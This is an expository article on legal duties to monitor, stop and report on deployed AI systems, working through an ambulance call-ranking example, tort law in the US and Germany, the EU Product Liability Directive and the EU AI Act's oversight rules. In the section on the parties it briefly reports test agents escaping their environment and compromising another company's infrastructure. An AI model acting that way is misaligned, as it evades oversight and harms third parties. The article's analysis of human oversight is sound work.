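# Duties to monitor, intervene in and report on deployed AI systems, and how to build them into technical designs

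## What it means to owe a duty to monitor, intervene or notify

Hospitals, banks, carmakers and public services now rely on artificial intelligence for work in which its mistakes directly affect people. Testing before release catches some faults, but others appear only in use, because conditions change or the system encounters a case no tester thought of. Legislators have begun to respond by imposing obligations that last as long as the system is running.

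A *duty to monitor* is a legal obligation to observe a system in use closely enough to notice specified problems. A *duty to intervene* is a legal obligation to correct, limit, suspend or stop a running system when a stated condition holds. A *duty to notify* is a legal obligation to tell a named party, such as the supplier, a public authority or a person at risk, about a danger or an incident. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains versions of all three.

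Suppose an ambulance service receives 1,000 emergency calls a day. It has bought an AI system that ranks the calls by urgency, and its dispatchers send out crews in that order. If the system ranks a heart attack below a sprained wrist, the heart attack patient may die waiting. Patients may also die if somebody notices the fault and switches the system off without a replacement, because the dispatchers then face an unsorted queue.

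Stopping a system in an emergency can be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts escalators, where pressing the red button is generally safe, with chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can set off a release. Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a stopped or limited system causes no further unacceptable harm, and some systems may not be able to reach one. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about driverless cars in cities. With no backup driver, the design has to settle what the car does even when no completely safe option exists. The law may also have to account for the danger of stopping. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (Rachum-Twaig, 2020) proposes reforming American liability law to require designers to build in emergency brakes, but warns that a careless shutdown, especially a remote one, may be negligent.

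### Why none of the duties works alone

Johnson, Tucker and Wang (2018), in *Monitoring and Intervention*, set out formally how watching leads to acting, with the electronic tagging of offenders as their case study. An observer chooses an attribute $P$ to look for in the behaviour of an entity $e$ that has characteristics $\chi$. For the ambulance service, $e$ is the ranking system, $\chi$ its current settings, and $P$ might be "ranks chest pain too low". The observation yields a judgement $j$, which can be a yes or no, a number, or a colour from green to red. The monitoring system then stores the record $(e, \chi, P, j)$, and there its work ends. A trigger condition $tc$ tests the judgement, and the result decides what happens to the settings:

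$$\chi_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} act(\chi) & \text{if } tc(j) \text{ is true} \\ \chi & \text{if } tc(j) \text{ is false} \end{cases}$$

New settings can produce new behaviour, which the monitor then observes. However, nothing changes in the world unless a separate "intervention infrastructure" of people and equipment receives a notification and responds to it.

The scheme has two consequences for anyone drafting a duty. First, the trigger tests the judgement, not the behaviour itself, so if the ambulance service measures only how fast the system ranks calls, wrong rankings will never set off the trigger, however sensitive it is. Second, a company could fully comply with a law that requires only monitoring by keeping records that nobody reads.

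When people do the monitoring, more can go wrong between the record and the response. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions that must hold for a person to monitor and intervene. The relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and read it correctly. To intervene, the person also needs authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. The list draws on a research seminar and earlier literature, and the paper tries it on four worked cases, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how often each condition fails.

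Time also belongs on the list. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a person who receives the evidence after an irreversible action cannot prevent the harm. If the ambulance supervisor sees yesterday's errors each morning, the warning can come up to 1,000 calls after the error, though it may still protect the next day's callers.

People can meet these duties without watching a system continuously. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats review and intervention as inseparable, but argues that people should need to monitor only on particular occasions, and that an intervention should normally leave the system able to carry on. Limiting monitoring in this way makes sense because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, people are bad at watching passively for long periods.

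Notification helps when the party that notices a problem cannot fix it. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, an overseer who cannot deal with a risk passes it to a level of the organisation that can, for instance from a radiologist to the system's developers. Rachum-Twaig extends notification to the people in danger, arguing that once a company monitors its robots, a duty to inform potential victims "immediately follows". Manufacturers in the United States may similarly have to warn buyers about a product already sold. How useful a warning is depends on what its recipient can do with it. The software company can repair the ranking model but cannot send an ambulance, while a caller who is warned can ring again or find a car.

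### Owing the duty and doing the work

Software can do much of this work. The ambulance service might install a second program that compares each ranking with what the crew found on arrival, raises an alarm when the two begin to diverge, and hands all chest-pain calls to a nurse. That program would monitor, notify and intervene without owing anyone a duty to do so.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, explain why by separating four senses of "responsible", which they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

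- *Causal responsibility*: the actor was a cause of what happened.
- *Role-responsibility*: tasks, moral duties or legal duties come with the actor's position.
- *Legal liability*: the law can punish the actor or make it pay.
- *Moral responsibility*: the event was the actor's own doing, and others may hold the actor to account for it.

An AI system can cause outcomes and have tasks, but it cannot owe legal duties because no legal system treats it as a person. A company can owe them because it is a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) confirms that this position has not changed, and says the most important feature of legal personhood is that a person who breaks an obligation faces consequences.

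Some scholars would go further and place legal duties directly on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools with limited human supervision. Under this idea, called "legal actorship without legal personhood", agents would have obligations but no rights, and their makers would have to build them to refuse unlawful instructions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that engineers cannot simply write obedience to the law into a deep-learning system, because they do not write out its behaviour as a set of fixed rules. Another difficulty is that unless someone can be fined, sued or disqualified, a "duty" on the agent adds little to the task its engineers have already given it. For now, a drafter has to name a person or an organisation. Zenor (2021), in *If You See Something, Say Something*, similarly concludes that where the law punishes any failure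 to report abuse, liability involving a home voice assistant would more likely fall on the company than on the device.

A drafter has to ask who owes the duty and, separately, what person or machine will carry it out. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and examined those in which a stop was possible but did not happen. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical means of intervening but nobody had clear authority to use it. For vehicles and robots, the means itself was mostly absent. Machine coding of incident reports is imprecise, so the proportions deserve some caution, but intervention requires both legal authority and a technical means, and supplying one does not make up for lacking the other.

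A duty can also be assigned to the wrong person simply because they are closest to the system. Porter and colleagues say an assigned role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Suppose the ambulance service makes one dispatcher per shift answerable for checking every ranking. That dispatcher has 86 seconds for each, with no breaks, and must also meet a target for fast dispatch. The role is clear, but it isn't achievable and it conflicts with the dispatcher's other duties. When such an arrangement fails, the person at the end of the chain can become what some writers call a "liability sink". Porter and colleagues cite the case of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering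 failures at the company.

### The parties

The EU AI Act defines the two main roles. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* uses it under its own authority. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) observes that the deployer's period of operation falls within the provider's. The ambulance service, for example, may use the ranking for two years, while the software company looks after the product from first release to retirement. Both can therefore owe duties over the same system at the same time.

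The *overseer* is the person whose job is to watch the system and who has the power to override or stop it. Baum and Laux compare the overseer to a switch, and a person whose approval the system needs before anything happens to a gate. A dispatcher who must confirm every ranking is a gate, and may click "confirm" repeatedly without thinking. A supervisor who can overrule a system that otherwise runs by itself is a switch, but counts as an overseer in their sense only if prepared for the job and able to act.

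The other relevant parties are the *infrastructure operator*, which runs the underlying servers or networks; the *authority*, a public body with powers over the others; and the *affected person*. In the ambulance example, each party can see and control roughly the following.

| Party | In the example | Can see | Can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Software company | Design, test results, fault reports from all its customers | The model: repair, update, withdrawal |
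| Deployer | Ambulance service | Its own calls, rankings and patient outcomes | Whether, and for which calls, dispatchers use the ranking |
| Overseer | Shift supervisor | Live rankings and alerts | Single rankings, and the change to a manual procedure if the service allows it |
| Infrastructure operator | Cloud company | Traffic and outages, rarely whether a ranking is right | Access to the servers, usually all or nothing |
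| Authority | Regulator | Reports, complaints, press coverage, whatever it can demand | Orders to the other parties |
| Affected person | Caller | Their own symptoms and their own wait | A second call, a complaint |

How much the authority can learn about a system depends heavily on where the system is used. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that user reports, outside research and news coverage provide information about a system on the market. When a company uses a system only internally, regulators learn what the company chooses to disclose.

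Detecting a harm and controlling its source can also fall to different companies. Perez recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, neither company could deal with the whole problem, because Hugging Face had seen the harm but OpenAI controlled its source. For the same reason, Rachum-Twaig declines to name one party as always best placed to stop a system. It may be the user on the spot or the designer monitoring from a distance.

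### The parts of a duty

A workable duty has seven parts: who owes it, what they must watch, the *trigger* (the evidence or event that turns a standing duty into an obligation to act now), the action, the deadline, the recipient of any notice, and the conditions for resuming operation. A duty only to monitor can omit some of these, but when a duty is supposed to lead to action, someone will have to decide any missing part during the emergency.

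An escalator accident shows what can happen when nobody in particular has a duty to intervene. Early on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The stop button was marked and within reach, but nobody pressed it until a transit employee arrived. McCluskey died ten days later. Any of the riders had the power to stop the escalator, but American law generally puts no duty on bystanders to help a stranger in peril, as Zenor notes. A milder version of this problem can arise even when two overseers are named. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring system with two overseers and found a risk that responsibility would become diffused between them.

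The deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. A 24-hour limit could run from the first wrong ranking or from the moment the supervisor understands what the alarm meant. The ambulance service could receive hundreds of calls between those two moments.

Drafters most often forget the conditions for resuming. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found none with a complete account of when a stopped system may run again. People have had to improvise them. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access came back in stages and was fully restored on July 1, after the company had trained a filter against the demonstrated method of bypassing its safeguards. An ambulance service that may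 have to go back to sorting calls by hand needs to know in advance what evidence would justify trusting the ranking again, because every hour on the slower procedure also harms patients.

### A failing system and a dangerous user

The danger can also come from the person using the system. If a user tells a chatbot that he plans to shoot a colleague, the conversation is evidence of a possible killing, even if the chatbot is working exactly as its provider intended. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* raises the question of whether a company that does nothing in such a case is negligent. It draws guidance from the duty that California's Supreme Court placed on therapists in 1976 to protect an identifiable person from a dangerous patient.

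In the notation of Johnson and colleagues, the entity $e$ is now a human being, which changes the rest of the duty. Shutting down the chatbot does not take the gun away from the person. The notice goes to the police or the intended victim, whereas notice of a software fault would go to the provider. A false alarm about a person can bring police to their door, while one about a ranking system wastes staff time. Privacy changes the most. Rachum-Twaig wants companies to monitor a robot's behaviour without exposing any personal data about the people it deals with, which is often a reasonable condition when monitoring for system failures. A company looking for threats cannot meet that condition because it has to read private conversations.

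A single call to the ambulance service could involve both dangers. A caller says that his brother is bleeding and threatens to kill him. Even if the system correctly ranks the call at the top of the queue, somebody still has to decide whether to tell the police.

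## When ordinary liability law obliges someone to act

A company that fails to monitor or stop an AI system may have to pay for the resulting harm even where no AI statute applies. The obligation then comes from tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for an injury. Many such claims are for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, claims over a failure to act are harder to win than claims over a harmful act, because courts start from the position that nobody has to rescue a stranger.

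### The rule against duties to rescue, and its exceptions

According to CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American textbook, everyone has a duty to avoid conduct that foreseeably harms others, but there is no duty to rescue. Lawyers call harmful conduct *misfeasance* and a mere failure to help *nonfeasance*.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, an actor whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care (section 7). An actor who did not create the risk has no such duty unless an exception in sections 38 to 44 applies (section 37).

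Under the exception in section 39, people whose earlier conduct, even if blameless, created a continuing risk must take reasonable care to prevent or limit the harm. Suppose the ambulance service's ranking system worked well when the software company released it, but now misranks calls because the callers have changed. The company could owe a duty to act under section 39 even though it did nothing wrong at release.

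A claimant may not need the exception. Courts treat a driver's failure to brake as careless driving, even though it is an omission. An ambulance service that runs a ranking system without checking it is arguably in the same position, because it is running the system carelessly. Abraham and Kendrick, in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, argue that the so-called affirmative duties involve conventional negligence, and Stapleton (2009) doubts that "creating a risk" marks the boundary as clearly as it seems to. This reasoning helps claimants against the software company and the ambulance service, but the cloud company, which only hosts the software, can more plausibly call itself a bystander.

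Duties to protect can also arise from a special relationship. Section 40 lists several, including those between carriers and passengers and between schools and students. Section 41 covers relationships with a person who endangers others, such as the relationship between therapist and patient that underlies the therapist's duty to warn. Neither section lists the relationship between software companies and the people their products affect. Courts can add relationships to the lists, but a claimant would have to persuade them to.

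The exception for undertakings fits the ambulance service better. Under section 42, someone who undertakes a service must perform it carefully if they know or should know that it will reduce another person's risk, and if either carelessness would increase that risk or somebody relies on the service. The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), where an ambulance took about forty minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack, and she stopped breathing. The court held that the ambulance service owed her a duty of care once it had accepted the call. If it had given a truthful arrival time, she could have travelled to hospital another way. A caller at the bottom of a faulty queue is in much the same position, although many American public services have immunities that would block the claim.

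A voluntary undertaking can create a duty even if it is narrower than a full rescue. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* reproduces a New Hampshire case about a tenant who was sexually assaulted at her apartment complex. The court reconciled the general duty of reasonable care with the rule that private persons need not protect others from criminals. It held that landlords have no general duty to provide security, but must take care in providing any security they choose to offer. By the same logic, a software company that promises its customers round-the-clock safety monitoring takes on a risk of liability that a competitor who makes no such promise may avoid.

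The starting point also varies between American states. Iowa adopted the Restatement's presumption of a duty in 2009, though *A Dereliction of Duty* (Smith, 2021) finds that the state's Supreme Court has often failed to apply it. Arizona's Supreme Court rejected any such presumption in *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), a claim over a man's death from a cancer associated with asbestos. Claimants there must prove a duty based on a recognised special relationship or on public policy, which is found mainly in statutes. An AI statute could therefore help establish a duty in an Arizona negligence claim even if the statute itself gives victims no right to sue.

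### Civil-law duties to assist

Many civil-law countries, where most private and criminal law is codified, punish bystanders who fail to help. Under section 323c of the German Criminal Code, anyone who fails to help in an accident or emergency commits an offence if help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The duty is broad, but it does little to make anyone monitor, because the offence requires intent. It could apply to a shift supervisor who knows that a heart attack patient is stuck at the bottom of the queue and does nothing, but not to one who never looked. It also doesn't apply to the software company itself, because German criminal law punishes only individuals.

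German law is much stricter towards a *guarantor*, a person legally bound to prevent a particular harm. Under section 13 of the Criminal Code, a guarantor who lets the harm happen can be guilty of the same offence as someone who actively causes it, although the court may reduce the sentence. Parents are guarantors for their children, and people who create a danger can become legally bound to prevent the harm it could cause.

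The Federal Court of Justice applied this to company managers in its leather spray judgment of 1990. Customers had reported breathing difficulties after using the spray, and some had developed fluid on the lungs. The managers met in May 1981 and decided against a recall. The court upheld convictions for bodily injury, although nobody had identified the substance responsible. It also rejected the defence that a manager who voted for a recall would have been outvoted. This matters for any company that has a committee decide whether to stop an AI system, because each member could otherwise escape liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted them.

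### Duties after the sale

Manufacturers have duties of their own towards the people their products endanger. In the United States, a separate volume of the Restatement deals with products. Section 10 requires a seller to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would do so. Four conditions must hold:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
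- It can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they do not know of the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

A toaster's maker often fails the second condition because it doesn't know who bought the toaster. The company behind the ranking system has a list of its customers and can message them within minutes. *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021) cites the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's argument that this growing proximity to customers could significantly expand the duties sellers owe, after a sale, to the people their products endanger.

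The first condition is harder to apply, because what a seller should know depends on how closely it should monitor its products. According to the commentary to section 10, constantly monitoring products in use is usually too burdensome to require. Prescription drugs and medical devices are an exception, and any seller may have to investigate once it has reason to suspect a serious hidden risk. For most products, then, the American duty begins when the seller receives a warning sign. The burden argument is weaker for cloud software, which can report on its own performance, but a claimant would still have to persuade a court of that.

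Section 11 makes the duty to recall much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires it, or if the seller volunteers to recall the product and does so carelessly. Recalls are expensive, and the drafters preferred to leave the decision to regulators. Withdrawing a cloud model costs far less than collecting a million cars, so expense is a weaker reason to limit the duty for such models, but section 11 contains no exception for software. If the software company has sent a clear warning, American law may not oblige it to disable the ranking.

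German courts have interpreted section 823 of the Civil Code, the general provision on wrongful injury, as requiring manufacturers to monitor their products in use. Manufacturers must collect and assess complaints (the passive duty) and search for information about dangers themselves, for example in scientific journals (the active duty).

The leading cases, from 1981, concern growers who lost fruit to apple scab, a fungal disease, because the fungus had become resistant to the fungicides they were using. The Federal Court of Justice held that manufacturers must monitor how their products perform after sale and warn users of dangers they discover. It also recognised that a product that merely stops working can be dangerous if users rely on it and therefore go without an effective alternative. An AI model that loses accuracy as conditions change raises the same problem. For example, dispatchers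 who trusted the ranking less would sort calls in some other way.

In the Honda case of 1986, the court extended the manufacturer's duty to watch for dangers to include those from combining its product with other companies' products. A motorcyclist had died riding a Honda fitted with another manufacturer's handlebar fairing, which could make the motorcycle unstable at speed. The software company may likewise have to find out how its ranking behaves when customers connect it to another company's speech-recognition program.

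A manufacturer that discovers a danger in its product does not always have to recall it. In 2008 the court refused to make a manufacturer reimburse a nursing-care insurer for refitting electrically adjustable care beds that had safety defects. It reasoned that a manufacturer must remove the danger but need not supply a safe product free of charge, and that a warning is often enough. The manufacturer may have to do more if users cannot judge the danger from a warning, or are likely to ignore it and put other people at risk. Both could happen at the ambulance service, because its dispatchers may be unable to tell which rankings are wrong, and the callers who bear the risk never see the warning. A German court could therefore order the software company to disable the faulty function but leave the ambulance service to pay for a replacement.

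### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives manufacturers a further financial reason to act. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, with exclusions for professional property and data. Discrimination or purely economic loss alone is not enough for a claim.

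Software counts as a product even when customers use it only through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is treated as its manufacturer in the recitals of the European Union's directive (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles). A deployer is normally not liable under the directive. The ambulance service would become a manufacturer if it built a ranking system for its own use, or if it substantially modified the purchased one outside the software company's control and put it into service. Otherwise, a claimant who blames the service for poor monitoring must rely on national law. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has no successor planned.

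#### Control and updates

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Under Article 11, it loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update necessary for safety, and the cause is within its control. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. The software company therefore remains responsible for the ranking system years after the sale. Article 7 also requires courts to consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product.

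Under the directive, the company has to pay compensation if the unrepaired defect in the ranking injures someone, but it has no duty to intervene in the strict sense. Recital 51 states that the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates, so a court could not use it to order a repair. The company may have a defence if it supplied a safety update that the customer failed to install, but this will rarely help a cloud provider that installs updates itself.

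The rules also reduce one reason a company might delay stopping or repairing its system, which is the fear that doing so would amount to admitting a defect. A court may take a recall or other safety intervention into account, but under recital 34 the intervention should not by itself create a presumption of defectiveness. Supplying a better version also does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

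#### Evidence and presumptions

Patients usually cannot inspect the system that harmed them. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents from existing records.

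The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier through presumptions, which a defendant can rebut:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
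| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both, as the case requires |

The second row includes products without the logging functions that the law requires. For the last row, the recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed national wording that could make this presumption easier to obtain, and questions whether the directive allows it.

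#### Which products, and where

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text said after December 9, which would have left products launched on that day under neither the new rules nor the 1985 directive, so the European Union corrected it in May 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification can make an old product count as a new one. According to recital 40, such a modification can come from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning. The ambulance service's existing ranking system could therefore come under the new rules after a major update in 2027.

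Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. About three months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an earlier stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its act in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules cover apps and AI systems from December 9. Austria still had no government bill in parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Delay matters to victims because a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. If a state is late, its courts must apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

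### Proving that action would have helped

A claimant who sues over a failure to act must also show that acting would have made a difference. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), an English hospital doctor declined to see a night watchman who had unknowingly drunk arsenic. The man died, but his widow lost her claim because treatment would have come too late to save him.

Suppose an update on Monday morning makes the ranking system rank some chest-pain calls too low, ten times a day. A reasonable monitor would raise the alarm after twenty errors, at the end of Tuesday. The family of a patient who died on Monday cannot win by arguing that there was no monitor, because a monitor would not have detected the problem by then. They would need a different complaint, such as inadequate testing of the update.

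The family of a patient who died on Thursday has a better case, but still needs a chain of hypothetical events. The alarm would have sounded before the call, the supervisor would have switched to manual sorting, manual sorting would have brought a crew in time, and timely treatment would have saved the patient. Let the probabilities, each assuming that the previous steps happened, be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8:

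$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.40$$

Although each step is more likely than not, multiplying their probabilities implies that the patient would probably have died anyway. Courts rarely do this multiplication, but English and American courts generally ask whether the defendant's care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. They compare what happened with what would really have happened if someone had stopped the system. If manual sorting is slow, the family cannot assume that the patient would have gone straight to the top of the queue.

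The second step should assume that the supervisor would have responded competently to the alarm. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties and said she would not have inserted a breathing tube anyway. The House of Lords held that this was a defence only if leaving the tube out would have been acceptable practice. By the same reasoning, the ambulance service cannot avoid liability by showing that its supervisor would have ignored the alarm, if ignoring it would have been negligent. Removing the uncertainty from this step gives $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.504$, just above one half, so the family wins.

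Two parties can also each point to the other's failure to argue that their own changed nothing. Suppose the software company never warned the service about the fault, and the service never read warnings anyway. Porter and colleagues suggest a test that avoids this problem. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The faulty ranking, the missing warning and the lack of any other check were together enough to delay the ambulance, but the faulty ranking and the lack of any other check would not have been enough on their own. A similar set includes the service's failure to read warnings, so both failures can count as causes.

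The new directive makes much of this unnecessary in a claim against the software company. The family must link the defective ranking to the death, but need not prove what a monitor would have found. Article 13 also prevents the company from reducing what it owes them because the ambulance service failed to act too. If the alleged defect is a missing update, however, the family must show that the update would have helped. In a negligence claim against the ambulance service, they must still prove what would have happened with monitoring.

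### Whether the law rewards not looking

If a company is liable only for dangers it knows about, monitoring can increase its legal risk. Every alarm creates a record that a claimant may use later, while a company without alarms can truthfully say that it knew nothing. The usual response is to hold companies liable for dangers they *should have known* about, so that failing to monitor is itself a form of negligence.

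The Learned Hand formula, an American test for negligence, helps to assess this reply. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies it to AI. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$. Suppose monitoring the ranking costs €200,000 a year and would prevent a fault with a 10% chance each year of causing €5 million of harm. Then $PL$ is €500,000, which is more than $B$, so failing to monitor is negligent.

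Under a rule that requires actual knowledge, the company saves €200,000 by not looking and pays nothing for the harm. Under a "should have known" rule it expects to pay €500,000, provided that every victim who deserves to win does win. Let $q$ be the share of the loss that victims actually recover. Not looking is a bad bargain only if

$$qPL > B,$$

which here means that $q$ must exceed 40%. If victims recover only 30% of their losses, the company expects to pay €150,000 and still gains by not looking.

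The reply's weakness is that not looking can also lower $q$. A company that never compared its rankings with patient outcomes leaves the family without data on what the comparison would have shown. Disclosure under the directive does not fully solve this problem, because it covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a company cannot hand over records it never made. Mandatory logging does more, since a product without the required logging function is presumed defective. If a manufacturer argues that nobody could have discovered the defect, the directive judges that claim against the most advanced level of accessible knowledge, so the ignorance of its own staff is no excuse.

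Courts also need some idea of what a reasonable search for problems involves. Htin warns that judges may otherwise infer carelessness from the accident itself. He proposes a continuing duty to monitor and repair, together with a central database of AI failures. Once a type of failure had appeared there often enough, a developer could no longer plead ignorance of it. Smart and colleagues would base fault on how thoroughly developers test a system and explain its limits to others, which developers can control even when the system behaves unpredictably. Both approaches let a court consider more than what the company actually knew.

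A "should have known" standard works best where the law already expects companies to actively monitor their products, as in Germany. It works less well under section 10 of the American Restatement, because a seller that usually has no duty to monitor can often argue that it had no reason to know of the risk. The exception for undertakings can also discourage monitoring, since a company that offers it may take on a duty it could otherwise have avoided. Legislators can remove this advantage of not monitoring by requiring every company in the same position to monitor and keep records.

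## What AI laws already require of providers, deployers and regulators

The EU AI Act requires companies to monitor *high-risk systems* and keep records of how they behave. These are the systems the Act regulates most strictly without banning them. Annex III lists many categories of high-risk systems, including those that classify emergency calls or decide who gets an ambulance first, so the ranking system is high-risk.

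The Act divides the work of stopping such a system among several parties. The provider must supply a system that people can interrupt. The deployer must monitor it and suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and the provider may then have to repair or disable it. If they do too little, a public authority can order them to act. Most of these duties do not apply yet.

### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties should have applied from August 2, 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, taking effect on July 27, six days before the original date. The European Union now has this timetable:

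| Provisions | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Authorities' powers (Articles 79 to 83), the Commission's power over general-purpose models (93) and, formally, post-market monitoring (72) | August 2, 2026 |
| Stop function (14), corrective action (20) and deployers' duties (26), for the uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
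| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

Authorities can make little use of the powers in the first row for now. They can order a correction under Article 79 only if a system violates the Act, and the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Until they do, authorities can mainly enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules. Article 72 is similarly limited, because it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have also been postponed.

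The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date from these duties until their design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the provider has sold the first unit of that type and model, so the software company could sell an unchanged ranking system to new private customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk rules. A publicly run ambulance service would have to comply by August 2030, but a private one could use the old version indefinitely.

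Machinery is now largely outside the Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including post-market monitoring, to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

### The stop function and the duty to use it

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers intervene in their operation or interrupt them. A provider can use a "stop" button or another method, but the system must halt "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define. The Act requires oversight measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so the provider has some choice about the design.

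The provider must assess these measures in its technical documentation before the sale and explain them in the instructions for use. According to one of the Act's recitals, the system should not be able to override its built-in constraints.

Article 14 does not oblige anyone to use the stop button, so its use depends on the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties in full. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

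Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to intervene if they have reason to consider that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed. They must suspend their use of the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, where it means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's purpose. If a triage system ranked one patient with a sprain wrongly, that would probably not qualify, but repeatedly misranking patients with chest pain would.

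One weakness is that the deployer's monitoring is based on instructions written by the provider. As Perez points out, the deployer has to respond to risks that remain when it follows those instructions, but the Act gives it no independent means of finding them. If the instructions covered only the speed of the ranking, for example, the deployer could follow them and miss every wrong ranking. The duty to suspend is a partial safeguard because it applies wherever the evidence comes from. Repeated complaints from ambulance crews could give the service reason to act even if its official monitoring showed nothing.

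The duty also covers only the deployer's own use. When one ambulance service suspends the ranking, a neighbouring service whose system has the same fault can carry on using it until the service discovers the problem or somebody reports it to them. Article 26(5) makes no exception for systems that are dangerous to switch off. A service without a manual procedure could therefore have to choose between breaking the law and leaving its dispatchers with an unsorted queue.

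### What the provider must do after the sale

The provider can see more than any single deployer because it can collect data from all of them. Article 72 requires it to run a post-market monitoring system that actively gathers and analyses data on how a high-risk AI system performs throughout its lifetime, to check whether the AI system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the AI system interacts with other AI systems.

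The provider sets out its method in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for these plans, but under the 2026 amendment it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The European Union justified the change by saying that providers need room to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The change will also make it harder for authorities to compare providers' plans.

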